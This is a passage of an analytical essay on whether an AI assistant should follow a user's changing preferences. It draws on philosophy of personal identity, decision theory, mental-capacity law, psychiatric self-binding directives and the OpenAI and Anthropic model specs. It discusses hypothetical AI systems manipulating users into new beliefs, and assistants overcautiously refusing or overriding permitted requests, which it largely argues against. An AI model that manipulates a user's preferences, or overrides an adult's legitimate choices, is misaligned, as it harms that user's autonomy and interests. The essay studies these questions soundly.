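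Commenters on Armstrong's post proposed several alternatives to a limit on distance. In one, the AI predicts everything that would follow from a change before making it, and refuses if the person's current self would object to any of the results. This would stop Armstrong 1 at the first step. The commenter who suggested this saw that it would also mean a committed racist stayed racist forever, and so proposed a compromise that allows at most two or three steps between the person and the extrapolated version.

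A limit on the number of steps is easy to check, but it doesn't restrict their size. In only two steps, the lawyer reached values that were as bad as possible by her original standard. Someone also has to decide what counts as a step, since a religious conversion could count as one step or a hundred small ones. The commenter would let the extrapolated version raise the limit later, which repeats Gandhi's problem because the person who decides has already changed.

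Another commenter suggested a debate between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 convinces Armstrong 1, the AI accepts Armstrong 7's values. If Armstrong 4 can convince him but Armstrong 7 can't, the AI goes only as far as the arguments persuade him. This has an advantage over a fixed limit on distance, because a racist who heard a good argument could move a long way, while Armstrong 7 would have to defend the destruction of all life to someone who doesn't want it.

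But a much more intelligent debater might win without being right. One critic asked whether hypnosis and clever manipulation would count as convincing someone. Armstrong 7's society might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with simpler minds, and think anything slower wasteful. The proposer answered that neither side could use a method the other would consider unfair if he knew all the facts. Someone else replied that choosing which facts are morally relevant is a large part of the original problem. They considered restricting the debate to written if-then statements with probabilities attached, but weren't sure that this would prevent manipulation or convince many racists. The proposer accepted that some racists might never be persuaded.

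The AI could also run several debates, with the arguments in different orders, and keep only the conclusions that all of them reached. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a similar requirement across people, where the AI acts only if most people's extrapolated wishes agree. Comparing the debates would reveal conclusions that depended on the order of the arguments, but not a pressure that acted in the same direction whatever the order, as the two-euro bonus does in the undercutting game.

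If a simulated person reflects for thousands of years, the designers could keep the original running and ask for his consent before each new version takes over. Or they could let the person try a change, then restore the earlier version and show him a record of what he had become. The trial would have to be long to reveal gradual drift, though a short one would catch an obvious mistake.

None of this is possible for the living Alice, because her assistant can't bring back the woman she was at thirty to argue with the woman she is at sixty. It has only what she wrote down or told it at thirty, and this record can't respond to anything she has learned since. If the assistant plays her younger self in the debate, it has to guess which arguments would have persuaded her, so it can influence who wins.

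## Whether the earlier or the later self should decide

When Alice at thirty and Alice at sixty want different things, her assistant has to let one of them decide or combine their preferences. Philosophers have mostly studied this choice in people who make promises or plan their own lives, while hospitals and courts have had to settle it for patients.

### The Russian nobleman

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, middle-aged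 and cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows an exception when something impairs the judgment of the person who received it. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she can refuse you later because your addiction makes you ask. But nothing impairs the older Russian's judgment. Parfit suggests that his wife may still feel bound because she made her promise to the young man she married, and her husband is now only that man's later self. Her promise would then be like one to a dead friend to help his children, from which nobody can release her.

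This way of thinking depends on a view of personal identity. Memories, intentions and lasting character traits connect a person to his past, and these connections vary in strength. Where they are weak, Parfit thinks we can describe a life as a series of successive selves, much as historians divide a nation's history into periods. He claims only that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

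Alice's assistant is in the wife's position, since Alice told it to refuse her later requests. But the Alice who orders fast food has almost all the memories and character of the Alice who gave the instruction, so she is hardly a new self. If nothing is clouding her judgment, the ordinary rule applies and she can release the assistant from her instruction. Parfit's argument better fits the lawyer who spent fifteen years moving from defending tenants to lobbying for landlords.

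Even in the Russian's case, the argument that the two selves are different people also counts against the earlier self. If the older Russian is a different person in the sense that matters, the young one gave away land that someone else was going to inherit. Parfit finds it plausible that a promise can bind only the present self of the person who makes it. The more an assistant treats the older lawyer as a different person from the younger one, the less reason it has to let the younger one decide for the older one.

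### Choosing a life before knowing what it is like

The young Russian thought he knew what he might become, but Paul (2019) argues in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* that the earlier self can't know enough to judge some changes. In Paul's example, Dracula offers to make you a vampire. A friend who has already accepted tells you that he is very happy, that you would be too, and that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one.

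Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and in doing so changes what you care about most. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to become a mother can read the research and ask her friends, but she can't learn from either what being a parent would be like for her.

Asking the vampires doesn't solve the problem, because the bite may have changed what they want. Commenting on Paul's book, the philosopher Krister Bykvist describes the choice as between consulting your present, career-driven self and consulting the family-oriented parent you expect to become. An assistant that knew Alice very well might predict that she would be a contented mother, but the prediction wouldn't show her what she was choosing, and her contentment, like the vampires', might result from the change in what she wants.

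Bykvist's own proposal, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), deals with someone who will prefer being single if she marries, and will prefer being married if she doesn't. Whatever she does, she will wish she had done the other thing. Bykvist argues that she should ignore how she would feel about a life she isn't leading, and that what counts is how she feels about a life while she is actually leading it. Suppose she would score the two lives like this:

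| | Her score for married life | Her score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 5 |

The scores that matter are the ones she would give each life while living it, which are 4 for marriage and 5 for single life. So she should stay single, even though she will then think marriage would have been much better.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) uses a similar comparison to explain what is wrong with the thought "I'll be glad I did it". Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. A child conceived three months later would not face this risk. If she had the first child, she would love it and wouldn't swap it for any other, so she would be glad she hadn't waited. But she would be judging both lives as that child's mother. She needs to compare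 how she would value life with the first child, as its mother, with how she would value life with the second, as its mother. In the same way, when final Alice says she is glad that her assistant soothed her worries, she is judging both her possible lives by the standards it gave her.

Bykvist's comparison doesn't protect people from manipulation. Bob would rate his life higher if he were converted than if he stayed as he was, so over a long life the comparison alone would favour converting him. In the marriage example, nobody else gains from making the woman easier to please.

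### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew would give every self a share in the decision. He compares a person to a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. She uses her own current beliefs, which should already take account of whatever evidence she has from her other selves. But she averages everyone's values. If self $i$ gives option $a$ a score of $U_i(a)$ and has a weight of $\alpha_i$, then an option with a certain outcome is worth

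$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a),$$

where the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, she also averages over the possible outcomes according to how likely she now thinks they are. Each option is scored only by the selves she would have if she took it, as Bykvist recommends.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, and as she is now it would frustrate her. But she has read studies showing that police training leads people to value conformity more, so she would probably come to like the job a great deal. Her scores are:

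| | Past Aneri | Present Aneri | Future Aneri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Conservation is worth 6 whatever the weights, because all three selves give it the same score. The value of police work depends on the weights:

| Weights (past, present, future) | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |

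The answer changes when the weight given to Aneri's future self passes one quarter, even though the facts about her and the predictions about her future stay the same. An assistant that chose the weights for her would in effect choose her career.

### What fixes the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on how people set the weights. He offers considerations they might find reasonable, all based on Parfit's idea of connectedness. People might give a self more weight if it made sacrifices they now benefit from, shares more of their memories and beliefs, or has values close to theirs on the matter in question.

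The philosopher Richard Brandt thought past desires should count for nothing. One challenge to this view is the case of Bill, a lifelong atheist who always wanted to face death without religion but is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If only his present and future desires count, he should call one, and many people find that uncomfortable. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them, which would make it unnecessary to appeal to his past desires. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* every day of a trip to the Vatican. A car accident on the way home leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her values have really changed and that it is acceptable for her to see one.

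Bill and Brenda would both ask an assistant at their bedside for a priest. The assistant might tell the two cases apart by what each person had said and done over the previous week, though many people would simply call the priest for both.

Giving equal weight to all of a person's selves sometimes favors giving in to oppression over resisting it. Aneri's numbers could also apply to a woman in an oppressive society who can either campaign to improve it, which would make life there worth 6 to her, or learn to approve of it, after which she would value life there at 18. Equal weighting implies that she should learn to approve of it. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, which is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves whose values are far from the person's present ones.

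This kind of weighting also makes it harder for one self to win by having extreme preferences. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. The more strongly his older self wants that, the more that self differs from the present Fernando and the less weight it gets. The same principle would give Bob little weight if an AI had turned him into a fanatic. But it protects him only if the weight falls at least as fast as his scores rise. If doubling the fanatic's enthusiasm cut his weight by only a third, the AI would still gain by doubling it.

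Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, responds by reversing Fernando's case. Fernanda now wants to spend 10% of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that she will later prefer to give the money to charity. If she gave most weight to values close to her present ones, she would commit the money to portraits now. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give Fernanda's older self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this too, since it accepts any weights that add up to 1, so Burri thinks it gives limited practical guidance. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

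Averaging can also give opposite advice depending on how finely the possible outcomes are described. Pettigrew gives the example of two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Both score staying at home at 0. Maura would score a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, while Noni's scores are the other way round. Each is 75% sure that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects it to be worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and they agree to go. But if they first average their scores for each kind of film, both kinds come out at −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that something similar can happen to one person deciding whether to adopt a child, although he argues that the problem can be solved. A designer who used his formula would have to decide how finely the assistant describes the outcomes.

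*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* uses Pettigrew's proposal as part of its case against freezing people's preferences. The proposal supports that case, since a frozen model gives future selves no weight, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should get. If Alice set the weights herself, her present self would control the result, and she might set them differently after another year with the assistant.

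### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule under which every self has a veto. The AI may adopt a policy only if every self the person could become would score it at least as high as the AI doing nothing. If $V_\theta(\pi)$ is again the expected total score of policy $\pi$ by the standards of a person in state θ, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, the condition is

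$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if none of the person's selves would score it below inaction. From these policies, the AI chooses one that no other in the set can improve on for one self without making things worse for another. The AI doesn't have to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, because it may use any influence that meets the first condition.

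Suppose that Alice will have toast if her assistant does nothing, and that she would score three dinners like this:

| | Toast (assistant does nothing) | Burger | Grilled chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at the clinic | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Alice tonight | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The assistant may not order the burger, because the Alice at the clinic would rather have toast. It may order the chicken, which both versions of Alice prefer to toast. So the rule allows a compromise when there is one. But suppose Alice could also become a vegetarian who would score the toast at 2 and the chicken at −5. The rule counts every state she could reach, even if she never reaches it, so the chicken is ruled out too and Alice gets toast.

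Each self added to the list can remove options but never add any, so the rule often permits only inaction. By the original Bob's standard, every exposure to conspiracy theories is 110 points worse than being left alone, so no policy that ever shows him any can pass. This is the right result for Bob, but Diana's scores are the same, so her trainer may never nudge her to exercise, even if she hired it for that purpose.

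The rule can even block an action because a self that only manipulation could produce would object to it. If the AI could turn Bob into a believer who would hate a lesson on checking sources, it couldn't offer that lesson to the original Bob, who might welcome it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very conservative. They suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

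### Privileging one self

A designer could instead choose one self, θ*, and have the AI maximise the score that self would give every step. One version is Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which favours the self a person would be after more knowledge and reflection. This approach always gives the AI a definite goal, and there is nothing wrong with it if the chosen self's standards lead to good results.

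The difficulty is choosing which self to privilege, because the original Bob and the believer would each choose himself. Privileging a self also doesn't preserve it. If the privileged self, θ*, is the young Derek, the AI encourages him to become a poet, and he turns into someone who hates poetry. If θ* is an idealised self, the person may never be able to become it, in which case nobody can ask that self whether the AI understood it correctly.

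These two rules are the last of the eight that Carroll and colleagues compare, and all eight have serious faults. Six can give the AI a reason to influence people in ways they might not want: those using real-time, final or initial scores, the natural-shifts objective, the one-step objective and the privileged self. The other two, the constrained objective and the unanimous rule, can make the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows how every self would score everything and how its actions would change the person, so better ways of learning people's preferences wouldn't remove the conflict.

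Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive standard of what is best for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the related conclusion that an AI should be aligned with the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Doctors and judges already work under standards of this kind.

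### The capacity test

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 gives most decisions to the person as she is now. Others must presume that an adult has capacity, meaning that she can make the decision in question. Anyone who denies this must show, on the balance of probabilities, that there is at least one of four things she can't do: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate a decision. The cause must be an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. The test applies to one decision at one time, so someone may be able to choose her lunch but not to sell her house.

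Under the Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity. In 2015 the Court of Protection, which hears such cases, considered a woman who had damaged her kidneys in an overdose and was refusing dialysis that would probably have saved her. She said she had lost her "sparkle" and didn't want to grow old without it. The judge accepted that many people would think her decision unwise but ruled that she had the capacity to make it, so the hospital couldn't treat her against her will.

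Alice would pass this test easily, since she can explain what fast food does to her health and say that she wants it tonight anyway. Her change in preference is not evidence of incapacity. Bob would probably pass too, because he has false beliefs but no impairment. The test is whether a person can make a decision, and manipulation can leave that ability intact. English courts can separately protect adults who have capacity from coercion and undue influence, and to do so they examine what the other party did.

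### Advance directives and the contented patient

The earlier self gains authority once the present one loses capacity. Under the same Act, an adult can make an advance decision refusing specified treatments. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, she must put the decision in writing, sign it in front of a witness, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. She can withdraw it at any time while she has capacity. It also lapses if she does something clearly inconsistent with it, and it doesn't apply if circumstances she didn't anticipate would have changed her mind. Without a valid advance decision, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider both her past and present wishes.

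The hardest cases concern patients whose illness has made them content with a life they once dreaded. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day. Dworkin supposes that Margo, while still competent, signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

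Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes *experiential* interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical* interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form opinions about her life as a whole, but Dworkin thinks the ones she once held still determine what is good for her. In his view, treating her would override the decision she made when she was still capable of deciding.

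The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this sacrifices the present patient to concerns the patient no longer has. People who sign such documents often know little about dementia, and they can't revise their instructions once they find out what it is like. Dresser also doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin assumed about giving their lives a coherent shape. Paul's argument supports part of this reply, since a healthy person imagining dementia is in much the same position as a human imagining life as a vampire.

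The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that the dispute had left out many patients between the two extremes. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's may still value things, such as helping other people or being treated with respect, even if she can't plan her life. Jaworska thinks carers should let these present values guide them and do the planning that the patient can't.

Dworkin gives the earlier self authority because the later self can no longer judge her life as a whole. However attractive this view is for Margo, it shouldn't be applied to Alice, who at sixty can still judge her life as a whole and may do it better than she did at thirty.

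### Self-binding directives in bipolar disorder

Psychiatry has an arrangement closer to Alice's instruction. Some people with bipolar disorder become manic, refuse treatment, and spend their savings or wreck their marriages before they recover. In a self-binding directive, a person agrees while well to hospital admission or treatment that she expects to refuse when ill. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

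The person describes the trigger herself, usually with her psychiatrist. She might write that if she has slept less than three hours a night for several nights and has started giving money away, she wants her doctors to admit her even if she says she has never felt better. She may well say this, because people with mania often find it pleasant.

Somebody else has to confirm that the trigger has occurred. In the Netherlands, a court authorises the compulsory care after a psychiatrist has examined her. In Washington State, people can choose whether they can revoke their directive while they lack capacity. A court or two health professionals, one of them a mental health specialist, must determine that a person lacks capacity. The admission she agreed to in advance can last no more than 14 days. Once she regains capacity, she can revoke the directive and write a new one that draws on what happened.

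In a British survey published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people with bipolar disorder what they thought of self-binding directives. Of the 565 who explained their views in writing, 82% endorsed the directives, 7% were ambivalent and 12% rejected them. Among those in favour, 89% said their main reason was that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Opponents worried about practical problems and human rights, and some considered their thinking when unwell to be valid too. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey and most were judging a proposal, so the figures don't show how satisfied people are after someone has enforced a directive against them.

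The main reason supporters gave was that illness can cloud their judgment, and they want others to overrule them when it does. This makes them like Parfit's smoker rather than his nobleman. Their support is therefore no evidence that people would want an assistant to overrule them after a clear-headed change of values.

### What carries over to an AI

An assistant could borrow from the way people write these directives. Alice's instruction to her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food has no trigger, time limit or means of cancelling it. A version modelled on a self-binding directive might cover orders placed after ten at night for the next three months, specify how the assistant should handle them, and let her cancel it on any morning. It could also, as the rules on advance decisions suggest, lapse if something she didn't foresee, such as an all-clear from her doctor,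 would have changed her mind. The assistant could also adopt the presumption of capacity and not treat an unwise request or a reversal as proof that something is wrong with her.

Overruling a manic patient is tolerable partly because mania comes in episodes. Psychiatrists know from many other patients what an episode looks like, and it usually ends, so the patient can say afterwards whether she is glad that her doctors followed the directive. Her opinion then carries more weight than it did when she signed the directive or when she refused treatment, because she has seen both sides. The lawyer who drifted from representing tenants to representing landlords has no episode to recover from. People with dementia don't recover either, which is partly why philosophers still disagree about Margo.

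The other feature is the outside assessor. A psychiatrist can meet the patient, talk to her family and check whether she has been sleeping, and a court can hear her objections. Alice's assistant may have only her messages. A week of messages sent at four in the morning could mean that she is manic or that she has a new baby. If the assistant helped to cause the change, it is also the least suitable party to certify whether her judgment is clouded. But convening two clinicians and a judge is impractical for a decision like whether to eat a burger, so the legal safeguards suit rare and serious decisions much better than the thousands of small ones through which Alice's values are more likely to change.

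## Setting the threshold and choosing what to do when it is crossed

For everyday decisions, an assistant needs a simpler procedure than a court's for deciding when a doubt about Alice is strong enough to act on. None of the tests gives a yes or no, so the designer has to turn the results into a probability and choose how high it must be before the assistant departs from what Alice now wants.

Each of the five questions a designer has to settle affects a different part of this decision. Whether the change is real determines whether there is anything to assess. Its cause mainly affects the probability that it is harmful. How far the person has moved affects how much she could lose if the assistant wrongly follows her. Whoever judges the change also determines how those losses are measured, since the original Bob and the believer would value a conversion very differently. The assistant's response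 determines how much a false alarm would harm her.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let $p$ be the probability that a change is harmful drift. If the assistant follows a harmful change, the person loses $L_{\text{follow}}$. If it stops following an acceptable one, she loses $L_{\text{stop}}$. The expected loss is $p\,L_{\text{follow}}$ from following and $(1-p)\,L_{\text{stop}}$ from stopping, so the assistant should stop when

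$$p\,L_{\text{follow}} > (1-p)\,L_{\text{stop}}, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L_{\text{stop}}}{L_{\text{stop}}+L_{\text{follow}}}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from wrongly following to the loss from wrongly stopping. It is 50% if the losses are equal and 25% if wrongly following is three times as bad.

To see what this does in practice, take some invented numbers. Suppose 5% of lasting changes are harmful, and the tests flag 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 lasting changes, 50 are harmful and the tests flag 40 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 acceptable ones. The probability that a flagged change is harmful is therefore

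$$\frac{40}{40+95} \approx 30\%.$$

If the two losses are equal, the assistant keeps following even after a flag, because 30% is below the 50% threshold. It switches to stopping when wrongly following is about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly stopping, so it stops if $L_{\text{follow}}$ is three times $L_{\text{stop}}$.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful drift is, which nobody has measured.

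| Share of lasting changes that are harmful | Probability after a flag | How many times worse wrongly following must be to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 12.4 |
| 5% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.5 |

If a second test with the same accuracy also flagged the change, the 30% would rise to 77%, provided the two tests' mistakes were independent. They often won't be. If one test uses Alice's account of why she changed and the other uses her approval of the result, a persuasive friend or the assistant itself could distort both.

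### Requests that can't be undone

The harm from wrongly following a new preference depends on how long the mistake lasts. If the assistant adopts a bad new preference about dinner and corrects it a month later, Alice has a month of worse dinners. If it sells her house, it can't undo the sale when it corrects the mistake.

Suppose that wrongly stopping does 1 point of harm, and that following a harmful change does 2 points if the person can reverse the result and 30 if she can't. The assistant should then stop if the probability that the change is harmful is above 33% for the reversible request, or above about 3% for the irreversible one. At a probability of 30%, it would follow her on the first request and stop on the second, even though the evidence about her is the same.

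But stopping can be irreversible too. A job offer may expire on Friday, and a dying father may not live until the end of a waiting period. In such cases $L_{\text{stop}}$ also rises, and the threshold may be no lower than for an ordinary request.

Small requests can also be harder to undo than they look, because acting on a preference can strengthen it. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. People also persist with a failing plan once they have invested in it. A first donation to a group might therefore make Alice more willing to give a second, even if she could easily afford to lose the first.

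### What stopping can mean

So far the formula has treated stopping as one action that prevents all the harm, but an assistant has milder and stronger options. Suppose a response costs the person $c$ if her change was acceptable, and prevents a share $f$ of the loss if it was harmful. The same reasoning gives each response its own threshold:

$$p > \frac{c}{c+f\,L_{\text{follow}}}.$$

Here are three responses when $L_{\text{follow}}$ is 10 points and the chance of harm is 30%. The costs and shares are again invented.

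| Response | Cost if the change is fine | Share of harm prevented | Threshold | Expected gain at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her about it | 0.1 | 20% | 5% | +0.5 |
| Wait a week | 1 | 50% | 17% | +0.8 |
| Refuse for good | 8 | 90% | 47% | −2.9 |

At 30%, waiting a week does the most good, and refusing permanently does more harm than obeying. An assistant that could only obey or refuse would have to obey, and would miss the benefit of waiting.

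Tracking a person's preferences has two parts: updating the model of the person and acting on it. Some responses affect only one part, so the AI has more options than continuing or stopping both.

| Response | Its main cost | When the assistant goes back to following |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and explain | Interruptions, and a question whose wording may sway her | When she answers, unless the answer raises a new concern |
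| Delay | Opportunities may pass | When the time is up and she repeats the request |
| Decline one act | She has to do it herself or go without | Immediately, for everything else |
| Update more slowly | Out-of-date help after every good change | When the new pattern has lasted for a set period |
| Return to the last model she endorsed | The loss of good changes along with bad ones | When she has reviewed the changes and kept those she wants |
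| Act only where her earlier and later selves agree | Often, no action at all | When she has settled the disputed subject |
| Bring in a trusted person | Her privacy, and exposure to that person's own interests | When the two have talked, or by a fixed date |
| Withdraw | All the help she was getting, perhaps when she most needs it | When someone other than the assistant has looked into the problem |

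Updating more slowly is the least visible of these options, which makes it easy to overuse. If an assistant gives each new week 10% of the weight in its model, a new pattern counts for half of the model after about seven weeks. At 2%, that takes about 34 weeks, so someone who has just become a vegetarian would get steak recommendations for most of a year and might never learn why. The assistant should therefore tell users when it starts updating more slowly.

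If the assistant returns to an earlier model of Alice's preferences, it should choose a version that she reviewed and approved before the suspected cause of the change began. This means asking her to review the model from time to time while nothing is wrong. After going back to the earlier version, the assistant should keep recording what she says now. Otherwise it will have no evidence that her new preferences have lasted.

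Withdrawing is often the worst choice, even though it looks cautious. If an assistant stops helping a man who is losing his rent to an online casino, he can still gamble but no longer has its help with his budget.

However the assistant responds to the change in Alice's preferences, she must be able to end that response without changing her mind back. If the assistant resumes following her preferences only when she wants what she wanted last spring, a check meant to be temporary locks in her old preferences. The check can instead end after a set time, a conversation or a review of the evidence, whatever she decides.

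### The override problem

Suppose Alice disagrees with the response and tells the assistant to drop the rule. If she can cancel the rule whenever she likes, it fails in the cases she wanted it for, because Bob the believer would cancel his at once. But if she can't cancel it, the assistant is overruling an adult about her own life.

The most promising solutions let people cancel a rule, but not on impulse. British gambling rules do this for online deposit limits. A customer can lower her limit immediately, but an increase takes effect only after at least 24 hours. An assistant could likewise let Alice cancel any of its rules after a day's wait. This works well when the impulse comes from hunger, anger or a salesman on the phone, but it does little in Bob's case, because he will still be a believer the next day.

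A longer-lasting change needs a second person's agreement. Alice could name her sister as the person who must agree before a particular rule ends, as the young Russian did with his wife. But her sister may die, fall out with her or want the money herself, so Alice must be able to replace her. A manipulator would ask Alice to do this. A waiting period before the replacement takes effect helps, especially if the assistant tells the sister about the planned change.

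Some people want rules they can't cancel. In 2006, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported an experiment with a bank in the Philippines that offered customers an account blocking withdrawals until a date or balance they chose. 28% of those offered the account accepted. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered it than in a control group. Such rules can therefore help the people who choose them, but most customers declined, which is a good reason not to make them the default.

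Each customer also set an end point for the account. A rule that a person's later self could never cancel would be much harder to defend. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the seller gives up all later use of that freedom. The same reasoning counts against letting Alice at thirty bind Alice at sixty with no way out.

The scope of the rule matters most. If it only stops the assistant from ordering fast food, Alice can still walk to the restaurant, so the assistant is refusing to help her rather than controlling her. But if the assistant also runs her bank account, her car and her front door, refusing to help her also controls her. A designer can therefore make a firm rule tolerable by leaving the person another way to act.

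Rules set in advance can also help a manipulator. A group that has won Alice over might have her tell the assistant never to mention her sister again, or to refuse if she ever asks to leave. The gambling rules are based on the assumption that stricter rules are safer, but an instruction that cuts Alice off from other people or from her own second thoughts should take effect only after the same delay as a cancellation.

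### The case against paternalism

The threshold formula treats Alice's authority over her life as one loss to weigh against another. Many people would reject this because they think an adult's right to decide settles who decides, even when she decides badly, and isn't a large $L_{\text{stop}}$ that a sufficiently large $L_{\text{follow}}$ can outweigh. Someone who gives her savings to a foolish cause has wronged nobody, and a friend who hid her chequebook would owe her an apology even if the cause failed.

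The false alarms make this worse. In the worked example, 95 of the 135 people with a flagged change were fine. If a million users each went through one lasting change, the tests would wrongly flag 95,000 of them. They wouldn't be a random selection, because people who leave a religion or a marriage, or come out as gay, often change quickly and in ways that their earlier selves and their families would have rejected.

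A woman preparing to leave a controlling husband may move money, stop confiding in her relatives and ask her assistant to keep secrets. This behavior closely resembles that of someone joining a cult, and the trusted person she named five years ago may be her husband. An assistant that delayed her transfer and called him could put her in danger.

It also matters who sets the thresholds, because a company that chose $L_{\text{stop}}$ and $L_{\text{follow}}$ for everyone would be deciding for millions of people which changes in their preferences deserve suspicion. OpenAI has given a similar reason for having its models follow instructions. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality very broadly. A company could also use a stopping rule for its own benefit, for example by classifying a customer's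 wish to cancel her subscription as out of character.

Mill argued against paternalism but allowed one kind of interference. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since the person crossing doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain, Mill thought others should only warn him and let him decide.

This leaves room for a question, for a short delay when there is no other chance to warn someone, and for rules that people set for themselves. It counts heavily against an assistant that reverts to an old model of someone, or refuses her for long, because of a probability it calculated. The argument is weaker when another party has taken control of the choice, since following Alice's instruction may then mean following someone else's. It is also weaker when the assistant helped to change her, since it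 can't then claim to be leaving her alone. But in ordinary cases the presumption should favour the person as she is now, and the designer should set $L_{\text{stop}}$ high for anything stronger than a question or a short wait.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five core values. These are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change (Constantin, *OpenAI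 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec passage closest to Alice's problem, which concerns requests that someone might regret. Under that passage, GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, or that a harder choice would better serve her deeper commitments. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that GPT should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection, and then let them go ahead.

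The Spec also has a new section on memory, which restricts how a model updates its beliefs about a person. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that GPT shouldn't store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and that inferred preferences never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, GPT should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

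These rules would have stopped the assistant that decided its user was procrastinating and refused another image prompt. They don't settle Alice's case, because she gave both instructions explicitly. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), puts more weight on the model's judgement. It asks Claude to attend to people's immediate desires and final goals, respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It counts lecturing, condescension and needless check-ins as failures, and it doesn't treat unhelpfulness as automatically safe. But it asks Claude not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone requests them.

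The closest thing to a stopping rule there is about reliance on Claude, which is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can simply write it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. An earlier statement can therefore change how Claude responds to a present request, much as Alice's instruction about food might.

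Both companies have parts of a stopping rule. OpenAI has a trigger, the expectation of regret, and a mild response. Anthropic has a standard for one kind of harmful habit. These provisions cover a request or a pattern of use, but they don't compare a person's present values with a dated record or set a probability at which to stop. The Spec's passage on regret nearly rules out letting a model's forecast override an explicit choice.

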